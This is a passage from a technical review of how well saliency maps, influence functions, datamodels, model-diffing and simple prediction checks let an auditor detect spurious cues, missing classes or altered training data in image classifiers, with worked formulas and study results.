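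They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but overwhelmingly because its predictions were wrong. They also relied on the predictions to reject a model whose top layer had random weights and a model that had to classify breeds it had never seen. The researchers note that this may be specific to dogs, since many people can tell when a model gets a breed wrong. People might pay more attention to the maps in a field they don't know, but they would also be less sure what a normal map should highlight.

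The larger 2022 study tested whether knowing about possible cues beforehand helps. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people and told only a randomly chosen group of them about possible spurious cues. About half of the 200 had trained a machine-learning model, but only 51 described themselves as researchers or practitioners in the field, and 52 had no familiarity with it. Participants again rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, this time on suitability for deployment. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of training images by influence functions, or only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

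| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about the cue and used TCAV rejected the defective model. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is effective when users don't know about the cue, and that only TCAV helps users who do.

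The uninformed participants' ratings are a little more encouraging. Without an explanation, they gave both models a 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they gave the normal model a 4 and the defective one a 3, and the defective model's ratings differed significantly from those given without an explanation. The maps may have made some people suspicious. But a one-point difference can also arise without any explanation, since informed participants who saw only predictions rated the defective model higher than the normal one, 4 to 3. The significance tests compare each explanation with no explanation. They don't test whether an explanation widens the gap between the two models, which is the important question.

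The researchers also don't say whether the pictures in the user study contained the cue. If they did, the uninformed participants overlooked or misjudged something visible. Otherwise, participants had to notice a fault in maps of ordinary pictures, which is much harder.

A rating also doesn't show whether the participant has understood the fault. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) uses a prediction task instead. The researchers trained a network on a biased set of husky and wolf pictures, modelled on a well-known case in which a network recognized wolves by the snow behind them. Participants studied five pictures with the network's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. The network was right on half of the pictures, so a participant who named the animal would do no better than chance. To do better, participants had to work out what the network was using.

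*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiment with 1,150 participants, reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the network's answers. A misleading map may therefore leave an auditor worse off than having no map. According to Adebayo and colleagues' review of the literature, an earlier study by Alqaraawi and colleagues found that LRP maps helped people understand an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new pictures.

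Newer user studies don't always test detection. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience each rated 60 gradient maps from a normally trained network and two adversarially trained ones. They rated whether each map was sufficient to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification, but they did not have to find a fault. High ratings in such a study show that people find a map convincing, which they may do even when the training data are faulty.

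Experts may do better than these participants. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a project in which radiologists used saliency maps to judge whether a model for lung images focused on side markers, arrows, annotations or image borders. A radiologist knows that an arrow has nothing to do with the disease. According to the survey, deciding which features are spurious is difficult without such knowledge, and standard explanation software is hard to use for finding the more complex shortcuts. Expertise helps most with visible cues, since a radiologist has no reason to know how much importance a normal network assigns to a slightly blurred region.

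### A program that learns to recognize abnormal maps

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human viewer with a classifier that predicts whether a map came from a model that relies on a spurious cue or from a clean one. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on maps from models whose maps it was not trained on. A score of 0.5 is chance, which means the classifier found nothing useful in the maps.

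The score has a basis in information theory. If half of the maps come from each kind of model, a viewer starts with one bit of uncertainty about the source of a map. For an ideal classifier, the average loss $\ell$, measured in bits, is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the map:

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{clean}}, P_{\text{cue}})$$

Here $P_{\text{clean}}$ and $P_{\text{cue}}$ are the distributions of maps from the two kinds of model, and $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different they are. Suppose a bright left edge appears on 90 percent of maps from models with the cue and on 10 percent of the others, and the maps don't otherwise differ. A classifier that looks for the edge is right 90 percent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the map provides 0.53 bits of information. In practice, the trained classifiers were too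 far from ideal for their loss to be a good estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

The researchers used two sets of computer-generated pictures: dSprites, which contains flat shapes such as hearts and ovals, and 3dshapes, which contains solid objects. The models had to recognize the shape. The cue, which was tied to one class, was a small square in the top left corner, a vertical stripe near the left edge, or random noise over the whole picture. For each cue, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, all with different starting weights. The map classifier learned from Integrated Gradients maps of 70 models of each kind and then had to classify maps of the other 30 of each kind, made from pictures that were also new to it. The table shows its accuracy.

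| Pictures | dSprites, square | dSprites, stripe | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, stripe | 3dshapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Cue's class, with cue | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Other classes, with cue | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Cue's class, without cue | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
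| Other classes, without cue | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The last two rows matter most to an auditor who has only ordinary pictures. Even when a picture had no cue and belonged to an unrelated class, its map contained some evidence that the model relied on the cue. On 3dshapes, this evidence was enough to identify almost every model, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious difference in the maps. The finding agrees with Denain and Steinhardt's result for the printed-number models and extends it to noise, which has no specific location in the picture.

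Part of the difference between the two datasets may come from Integrated Gradients itself. Most of each dSprites picture is black, so with a black baseline, the maps are empty except at the shape and any cue. The pictures in 3dshapes have coloured backgrounds, so the whole map can reflect how the model has changed.

The accuracies are for single maps, but an auditor can look at many maps from the same model. If the classifier is right on 60 percent of the maps and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 maps is right about 85 percent of the time. The real gain would be smaller because the quirks of one model affect many of its maps. The 60 test models are a modest sample. A map classifier that misjudged one model in twenty would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 60 right.

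The classifier has to learn from models with the same cue. The "unknown spurious correlations" in the paper's subtitle are unknown only in the sense that the cue need not appear in the test picture. In the main experiments, a classifier trained on models with the square always had to recognize other models with the square. To build such a classifier, an auditor would have to suspect a particular cue and train dozens of models on it, which would take much more work than pasting the cue onto test pictures.

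A more useful test would be to train the classifier on models trained with square and stripe cues, then give it models trained with noise. If it recognized them, there would be some common sign of spurious training that an auditor could look for without knowing the cue. Cardozo and colleagues found their scores robust to the choice of architecture and optimization procedure, but this doesn't show whether the classifier would work on new cues. The simple pictures are another limitation, because normal models trained on photographs may differ from each other in many more ways than models that only have to recognize a heart or an oval.

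### How far the two studies from 2022 conflict

The two papers' results can both be true, although their full titles seem to contradict each other. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, while Cardozo and colleagues reply that some may be effective. The user study measured what people noticed when they inspected a model without practice, whereas the test with the map classifier measured what information was available after training on maps from 140 labelled models.

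Two studies conflict over what the similarity of maps shows. Adebayo and colleagues took a high SSIM between maps of defective and normal models as a sign that the maps would not alert an auditor. On 3dshapes pictures without the cue, Cardozo and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.81 to 0.85, which is high by the earlier paper's rule of thumb, yet the map classifier was almost always right. Highly similar maps can therefore still contain evidence, though high similarity may be a reasonable indication that a person won't see it.

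Cardozo and colleagues did not test people, so their statement that the evidence is often imperceptible rests on their own inspection of the maps. The participants in the user study had no chance to learn the difference from examples. An experiment that gave people a few hundred labelled maps to practise on would show whether they could learn it, and whether the practice helped them with a new cue.

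The two studies also suggest that the most informative explanation may not be the easiest to use. In the user study, only a concept-based method led informed participants to reject the defective model. In the classifier study, a different concept-based method had the lowest accuracy of the three kinds of explanation for five of the six combinations of dataset and cue. Someone who suspects a cue can easily interpret a high score beside its name, even if that score contains less information than a map with thousands of values.

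Neither paper demonstrates a way to find an unknown cue. Finding one requires a method that does not learn from examples of the fault.

### Looking for patterns in many maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, in 2019 to find the different strategies a model uses for the same class. It sorts attribution maps into groups, and the auditor doesn't have to specify what to look for. If most maps of horse pictures highlight the horse and a few highlight the lower edge, those few form their own group. The auditor then only has to inspect one or two pictures from each group.

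*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) describes a version for brain scans. The researchers compute LRP maps and reduce the resolution of the scans and maps. They then group similar maps by spectral clustering, choose the grouping with the clearest separation and average the maps in each group. They plot the groups in a diagram that places similar maps close together.

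Spectral clustering starts from a table $W$ that lists how similar each pair of maps is. With $D$ as the diagonal table of row sums, the method computes the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$. The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates the number of groups. For example, take four maps that form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&-1&-0.05&-0.05\\-1&1.1&-0.05&-0.05\\-0.05&-0.05&1.1&-1\\-0.05&-0.05&-1&1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

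The eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The large gap after the second shows there are two groups. The eigenvector for 0.2 is proportional to $(1,1,-1,-1)$, and its signs identify the members of each group.

In the brain-scan study, the Alzheimer's classifiers learned a shortcut from a routine processing step, in which software removed the skull from the images. Nobody had planted a cue, and a watermark check would have missed the shortcut.

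Clustering attribution maps can suggest what a model relies on, but it can't show that the model relies on the feature a group shares. It led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the photographer's watermark on the horse pictures, a finding that Clark and colleagues have since questioned. A shared feature is therefore a reason to run a test, such as removing the watermark and checking whether the predictions change. Clustering also can't find a backdoor from the maps of ordinary pictures, because those pictures don't contain the backdoor's trigger.

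A method that compares maps position by position may also split up a cue whose position varies from picture to picture. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) avoids this by dividing each picture into meaningful regions and adding up the importance of each kind of region over many pictures. The resulting table could show, for example, that a model relies on water to identify a class of boats, wherever the water appears. In tests on an artificial dataset based on ImageNet and on a set of action photographs called BAR, the tables revealed shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of the pictures, which are easy to miss in a random sample of single maps. However, the method can only assign importance to regions, and a change of hue or compression doesn't belong to a particular region.

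### Measuring overlap with an object

Instead of looking for groups, an auditor can measure how much of the importance falls on the object itself. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, propose a score for the overlap between two maps, or between a map and a mask that marks an object. They first scale each map so that its values sum to 1. For the scaled maps $\hat M_1$ and $\hat M_2$, the score is

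$$B(M_1,M_2)=\frac{\sum_i \hat M_{1,i}\,\hat M_{2,i}}{\sum_i\left(\frac{\hat M_{1,i}+\hat M_{2,i}}{2}\right)^2}$$

Identical maps score 1, and maps with no overlap score 0. A score in between can differ from the share of importance that lies inside the object. For example, if a map has two cells with equal importance and the object fills only the first, the score is $0.5/(0.75^2+0.25^2)=0.8$, although half of the importance lies outside the object. Scores are therefore useful mainly for comparison with each other.

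Researchers trained 20 ResNet-18 networks at each level of correlation between bird and background in Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto backgrounds of water or land. They then computed Grad-CAM maps for a test set without that correlation. The overlap between map and bird averaged 0.72 for networks trained with no correlation and 0.42 for networks trained on backgrounds that always matched the bird. The standard deviation across networks was only 0.02 to 0.03, so a single network trained on the fully correlated data would stand out clearly from those trained without the correlation.

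This is one of the better results for saliency maps. The auditor has to know where the bird is, but she doesn't have to suspect the background. However, the change was large and also visible in the predictions, where accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 81 to 21 percent. In the figures Serianni and colleagues report, the overlap fell by 42 percent and this accuracy by 74 percent, which contradicts their statement that the overlap almost exactly mirrors the proportional fall in accuracy.

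CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labeled attributes, was a harder test. Serianni and colleagues compared the map for each attribute with the map for the label "male" on the same portrait. The overlap was highest for "wearing lipstick", at 0.94, and lowest for "black hair", at 0.63. The networks used the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth to detect lipstick, probably because lipstick is strongly correlated with the "male" label.

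The researchers then altered the training data directly, changing the proportions of the groups so that the correlation between a hair attribute and "male" varied from −0.5 to −0.1 while the number of pictures stayed the same. The overlap changed strongly with the correlation for wavy hair, but did not change significantly for blond hair. An auditor who compared these scores could therefore notice the altered data for wavy hair and miss it for blond hair.

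Serianni and colleagues suspect that the networks use some unlabeled property that links blond hair to the "male" label. The networks may also have started using the same region differently, which would leave the importance where it was. The researchers acknowledge that Grad-CAM maps contain no information about colour, texture or shape. For example, the map for eyeglasses overlapped with the "male" map at 0.86, although the two labels were only weakly correlated. When the researchers trained separate networks on portraits with and without glasses, the "male" maps highlighted the mouth in portraits with glasses and the eyes in portraits without them. The original networks had probably used different features of the same region for the two labels.

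### Detectors for changes after training

Some monitoring software also looks for changes in attributions, but it usually addresses a different problem. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the model stays the same and the data it receives may change. The researchers compute SHAP values for data like the training data and for new data, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. If this classifier's AUROC is close to 0.5, the original model treats both sets of data alike, while a higher value indicates a shift. By design, the method doesn't detect changes in features that the original model doesn't use.

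The detector was developed for tables, such as census records, rather than images. For a model trained to predict income in California in 2014, it found the largest shift in data from Puerto Rico in 2018, mainly because of place of birth. This result doesn't show whether the California data were faulty to begin with. If the inputs stay the same and only the correct labels change, a fixed model's attributions also stay the same, so the detector cannot find that change without labels.

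One of the paper's examples does compare two models trained on different data. Its basic idea works with linear models of two independent features with the same variance:

$$f(x)=2x_1+x_2, \qquad h(x)=x_1+2x_2$$

If both features have variance $\sigma^2$ and the same mean, the outputs of the two models have the same distribution, with variance $5\sigma^2$. But the attributions of the first feature have variance $4\sigma^2$ in the first model and $\sigma^2$ in the second. The attributions therefore show a difference that can't be seen in the distribution of the outputs. An auditor with both models could also find it by comparing their outputs on the same input, which are 2 and 1 for $x=(1,0)$.

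An auditor could apply the same idea to images by training a classifier to tell the suspect model's attribution maps from a reference model's maps of the same pictures. This would not require examples of the fault. But normal models' maps also differ, so the classifier might separate any two models almost perfectly. Its accuracy would suggest a fault only if it separated the suspect from the reference models more easily than it separated the reference models from each other. Neither Mougan and colleagues nor Cardozo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers.

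## Tracing predictions to training images, and checks that need no maps

Training-data attribution traces a prediction to training images, where a training-data shift begins, whereas a saliency map highlights parts of the test image. Attribution of this kind requires the training set, which the auditor could also examine directly. It is therefore worth using only if it shows something that inspecting the data or the model's predictions would miss.

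### What an influence score estimates

An influence score estimates how the loss on one test image would have changed if one training image had been missing. Retraining without that image would answer the question, but only for that image, and ImageNet has more than a million. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. If training image $z$ had a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss, the best parameters would move by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how strongly the training data resist a move in each direction. Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss gives the influence:

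$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Leaving out one of $n$ images amounts to an extra weight of $-1/n$, so the predicted change in the test loss is $-I/n$.

A model with a single parameter shows how accurate the approximation is. Fitting a number $\theta$ to the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the loss $(\theta-y)^2/2$ gives $\theta=3$, where the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the value 6 is −3. The formula predicts that leaving out the 6 moves $\theta$ by −3/4, to 2.25, while refitting gives 2. With $n$ values, the predicted change is $(n-1)/n$ of the actual change, so the error hardly matters when $n$ is a thousand. But if $m$ values are left out, the sum of their scores is only $(n-m)/n$ of the actual change. A training-data shift usually affects many images at once, and Koh and Liang left the effect of whole groups as an open question.

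In their most relevant example for an auditor, they trained a simple linear classifier on the hospital records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not clearly reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. For a misclassified child, however, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

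The researchers thus used the scores to trace an error to the gap in the data that caused it. But they started with a child the model had misclassified, so they already knew about the error. A table of outcomes by age group would also have shown the odd proportion among the children, if someone had thought to check age.

### More accurate scores and their cost

The approximation is less reliable for deep networks. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so its Hessian has more than 600 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by computing only its products with gradients. A more basic problem, according to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), is that the Hessian of a deep network has no inverse because many changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged. That paper replaces the inverse with random sampling of nearby parameters, while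 Koh and Liang add a small constant to the Hessian. With the constant added, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 for a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters.

Researchers now mostly measure accuracy with the linear datamodeling score. They remove random parts of the training set, retrain, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs. The most direct way to do well is to fit a datamodel. This means training thousands of networks on random subsets $S'$ and fitting a linear formula for the output on test image $x$:

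$$f(x, S') \approx \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_{x,i}$$

The weight $\theta_{x,i}$ then shows how much training image $i$ contributes to the output.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, reached similar accuracy at less than a hundredth of the cost. They approximate the network by a linear function of its parameters, so that each image is described by its gradient, and shrink the gradient to a short list $\phi$ by random projection. For one network, the scores for image $x$ are

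$$\tau(x) = \phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q$$

where $\Phi$ stacks the lists for all training images and $Q$ contains $1-p_i$, the probability that the network does not assign to the correct label of training image $i$. They average over several networks trained on random subsets and set small scores to zero.

If a spurious tag makes the network 99 percent sure of a training image's label, the factor $1-p_i$ is 0.01. For a mislabeled image whose given label has a probability of 10 percent, it is 0.9. Each tagged image may therefore score low because the tag makes it easy to classify, while odd and mislabeled images score highest. Tagged images were still among the most influential in the planted-cue tests, so the effect doesn't always hide them.

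*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence of training images exactly by differentiating through the whole training run. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 percent subsets of CIFAR-10, retrained a ResNet-9, and found a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fix the starting weights and the order of the images, so the results apply to one specific model. Earlier methods estimate what retrained models would do on average, which is less useful to someone with a single suspect model.

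The exact method has to go back through the original training steps, so the finished network alone is not enough. Its result is valid only if small changes in the data weights have regular effects on the outcome, which, as *MathaMAGICal* (2026) points out, depends on the training recipe. It also needs a separate pass for every prediction. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of passes by using the fact that one pass can handle any weighted sum of predictions, so an auditor could trace the average loss on all harmonica pictures in one pass instead of fifty. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) does most of the computation at an earlier stage, so that each new test image takes only two ordinary runs of the network.

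Even perfect scores can only rank images that are in the training set. If a model never saw a backpack in training, the top-ranked images for a picture of one would be purses and other bags. The absence of backpacks would be a useful clue that a saliency map can't give, but counting the training labels would show this immediately.

### Marking regions in the training images

A ranking doesn't show what the model learned from an image. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, address this by computing a saliency map for the training image. They first measure how similarly a training image and a test image would change the parameters:

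$$S(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z),\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

A small training step on $z$ lowers the loss on the test image if the score is positive and raises it if the score is negative. The cosine ignores the length of the gradients, so it does not penalize images that are easy for the network to classify. In the researchers' trials, influence functions often returned atypical images, while this score returned images that looked like the test image.

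They then take the gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image and smooth it with SmoothGrad. The resulting map depends on both the training image and the test image. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlighted whichever of the two the test image showed.

To check the maps, Bacha and George paired each of 50 CIFAR-10 test images with 20 helpful images that the network had not trained on. They kept only the most influential pixels of each helpful image, replaced the rest with the average colour, and took one training step on the altered image. Keeping the most influential 20 percent of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20 percent raised it by 0.08. The difference was no longer clear when they kept 70 percent of the pixels. The maps therefore identify useful pixels, although the published confidence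 intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 1,000 pairs as independent.

To test a shortcut, the researchers added a red square to the training pictures of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network then mistook many unmarked sheep for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in such a picture because there was no square. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the maps of those images highlighted the square.

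This is an advantage over a map of the test image, because the method revealed a cue that the test image did not contain. But an auditor who opened a few training pictures of sheep would have seen the square at once, and the low accuracy on sheep would have given her a reason to open them. The map adds evidence that the network uses the square.

In another experiment, they varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured patch from 0 to 100 percent and added the same patch to test pictures of ships. As the share rose, the patch gained importance in the maps of harmful training images. However, the researchers used only five ships at each level, and they had to know about the patch before they could add it. Once it was added, the predictions alone revealed its effect. Accuracy on the marked ships fell quickly as more dogs had the patch, while the network continued to recognize unmarked dogs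 until nearly all the training dogs had it. Adding a suspected cue to another class is therefore a much more sensitive test than measuring ordinary accuracy.

Bacha and George did not test blur, hue or brightness. Their maps assign importance to pixels, so a cue that covers the whole training image would be as hard to see in them as in any other saliency map. But the auditor would be looking at the altered image and might notice the alteration.

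### Comparing two ways of training

Two models can give the same correct answer for different reasons. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) looks for such differences by comparing which training images two training procedures rely on. The auditor does not need to suspect anything specific beforehand.

They fit a datamodel for every test image under each procedure and scale its weights to length 1. From the weights $\theta^{(1)}$ of the first procedure, they subtract the part that points in the same direction as the weights $\theta^{(2)}$ of the second:

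$$r = \theta^{(1)} - \big(\theta^{(1)}\cdot\theta^{(2)}\big)\,\theta^{(2)}$$

Suppose the first procedure gives two training images weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and the second gives them 1 and 0. The residual is $(0.8, 0.6) - 0.8\,(1,0) = (0, 0.6)$, so only the first procedure relies on the second image. Principal component analysis then finds the combinations of training images that account for most of the variation in these residuals. For each combination, the researchers look at the test images that match it best and guess what those images have in common.

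In one case study, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks to recognize 17 kinds of animal, with and without random cropping and mirroring of the training images. Accuracy was 89 percent with cropping and mirroring and 81 percent without. One group of test images contained salamanders with yellow spots, which suggested that cropping and mirroring had made the networks rely more on the spots. To check this, the researchers added a faint pattern of yellow dots to all the test images and averaged the effect over 500 networks of each kind. Confidence in "salamander" rose by 14 percent in networks trained with cropping and mirroring and by 2 percent in the others, and a stronger pattern widened the gap.

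The confirmation is convincing because it doesn't depend on the datamodels or on anyone's interpretation of the images. But it leaves some doubt about which property of the pattern matters, since yellow dots also change the image's overall colour.

Another case study comes closer to a training-data shift. The researchers trained networks on Waterbirds, either from scratch or after pretraining on ImageNet. Adding a yellow square raised confidence in "landbird" by 12 percent in the networks trained from scratch and lowered it in the pretrained ones. Adding a human face to the background raised that confidence by up to 4 percent in the pretrained networks and had no significant effect on those trained from scratch. The ImageNet data had left a small, specific trace. But the two kinds of network differed greatly in accuracy, about 89 versus 64 percent, so accuracy alone would have revealed the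 change.

Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis using only test images for which both procedures usually led to the same predicted class. They found nearly the same combinations of training images as before for five of the six features they had studied, and a fairly similar one for the human face. Comparing predicted classes would have revealed no difference on those images, though comparing probabilities might have, because two networks can both predict "salamander", one with 95 percent confidence and the other with 60 percent.

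Training the networks takes too much compute for most audits. The researchers trained 120,000 networks for each procedure in the salamander study and 50,000 in the others, although a tenth as many gave similar datamodels in the Waterbirds study. TRAK could presumably replace most of this training.

ModelDiff also assumes that both training procedures use the same images, since each weight refers to a particular image. The auditor could match each image with a blurred face to its original, but images from a missing class would have no counterparts. Shah and colleagues tested neither case. Because ModelDiff compares training procedures, she would also have to repeat the developer's training, which she can't do with only a finished model.

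### Comparing models by learned concepts

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 compare what networks compute internally. Most use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$z = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Training makes $\hat h$ resemble $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. To find out what a feature stands for, a person looks at the images that activate it most. Unlike TCAV, the method doesn't require a list of concepts in advance. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it to compare the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. In one example, a feature responds to dental imagery.

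If an auditor trains a separate autoencoder for each model, she has to match the features afterwards. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for two models, with separate output weights $d_f^{(1)}$ and $d_f^{(2)}$ for each feature $f$. A common measure of how far a feature belongs to the first model is

$$\frac{\|d_f^{(1)}\|}{\|d_f^{(1)}\|+\|d_f^{(2)}\|}$$

A value near 1 means that only the first model uses the feature, and 0.5 means that both use it equally. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the technique to language models of different designs. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) tracks which of a language model's features change when developers train it to process images as well.

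*What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, a 2026 study of image generators from which developers have tried to remove a concept, instead trains the autoencoder only on the original model and then applies it to both versions. This makes it easy to see which original features have weakened. This approach could fail for a planted tag, because a normal classifier may have no feature for the tag, and the autoencoder would then have no entry for it.

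Nobody seems to have used these methods to compare a normal image classifier with one trained on altered data. They could help most with cues that have no location, since a feature for blur or darkness would have a single value for the whole model. But normal networks trained with different random seeds would probably also differ in some features, so the auditor would still need several reference models. She would also have to recognize the feature from example images, which is easier for a tag than for a slight change of hue.

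### Checks that use only predictions or data

The simplest checks need no attribution method. The table lists the most practical one for each of four changes.

| Change | Check | What it requires | What a map adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing class | Count how often the model predicts each class | Varied test pictures, no labels | Nothing |
| Mark tied to a class | Add the mark to pictures of other classes and count changed predictions | A suspicion about the mark | Can suggest the mark if a test picture contains it |
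| Brightness tied to a class | Brighten and darken test pictures and count changes for each class | A list of alterations to try and a normal model | Little |
| Blurred faces | Look at a sample of training pictures | The training data | Possibly a way to find affected pictures without those data |

If a class was missing from the training data, the model's accuracy on that class is zero. An auditor can detect this without labels by checking whether the model ever predicts the class. If a normal model predicts each of 1,000 classes equally often, 10,000 test pictures give about ten predictions per class. The chance that a given class never appears is $e^{-10}$, so the chance that any of the 1,000 is absent is less than 5 percent. Real models predict some classes less often, so the auditor would need more pictures to check those.

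The hard part of detecting a mark is thinking to look for it. Someone with the training data can average all the pictures in each class. If a class has 1,300 pictures and a given pixel's brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25 across them, the average has a standard error of $0.25/\sqrt{1300}\approx 0.007$. A mark that raises brightness by 0.5 in a tenth of the pictures raises the average by 0.05, about seven times the standard error, and its sharp edges would stand out from the rest of the blurry average image. The check fails if the mark's position varies. Someone without the training data can use a saliency map to identify a possible mark and then confirm it with the altered test pictures, which is probably the best use of a saliency map in an audit.

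A change in brightness is easier to suspect because there are few general ways to alter a picture. An auditor can brighten, darken, blur, compress and tint every test picture and see which classes gain or lose predictions. Normal models also react to such changes, so she needs at least one normal model for comparison. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, test pictures with altered lightness exposed a fault that the maps from four of the five methods did not show. If she had the training data, she could compare the average brightness of each class with that of the intended data.

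The auditor can also describe differences between image sets in words. Shah and colleagues used CLIP to find words that fitted a group of test images better than the whole dataset. These included "yellow", "lemon" and "sulphur" for the group with yellow birds, and "florist" and "faces" for the group with people in the background. *LatentDiff* (2026) compares two large image sets by computing sparse-autoencoder features for every image and listing those that are more active in one set than in the other. It should reveal a missing class or a common tag when applied to the delivered and the intended training data. It might also reveal compression or blur, since Ramos and colleagues showed that CLIP stores traces of image processing. That would only work if the autoencoder has a feature for these traces and somebody recognizes it.

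Blurred faces are easy to spot in the training data, since a random sample of 50 pictures will almost always contain several faces. They are much harder to detect from predictions. An auditor could compare the suspect model's accuracy on each class with a normal model's, but the usual test set has only 50 pictures per class. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15 percent of the pictures, the difference in their accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.15/50}\approx 0.055$ even when both are normal. The nine-percentage-point drop for harmonicas is about 1.6 times that, and roughly 50 of 1,000 classes would show such a drop by chance. With 500 harmonica pictures the drop would be clear, but the auditor would need a reason to collect them.

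If she suspects blurring, she can blur the faces in test pictures herself. A model trained on blurred faces should change its predictions less than a normal model does, though nobody seems to have published this test. If she doesn't suspect it, she can compare the two models' class probabilities $p$ and $q$ on every picture:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k(x) - q_k(x)|$$

For example, if one model gives "harmonica" a probability of 90 percent and the other gives it 60, and no other class has a lower probability in the second model, the distance is 0.3 even though both predict the same class. The case for maps adding information is strongest for blurred faces, because Denain and Steinhardt's comparison picked out harmonica pictures that the model probably still classified correctly. Running both comparisons on the same pictures would show whether the maps contain more evidence than the probabilities,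 which take far less computation.
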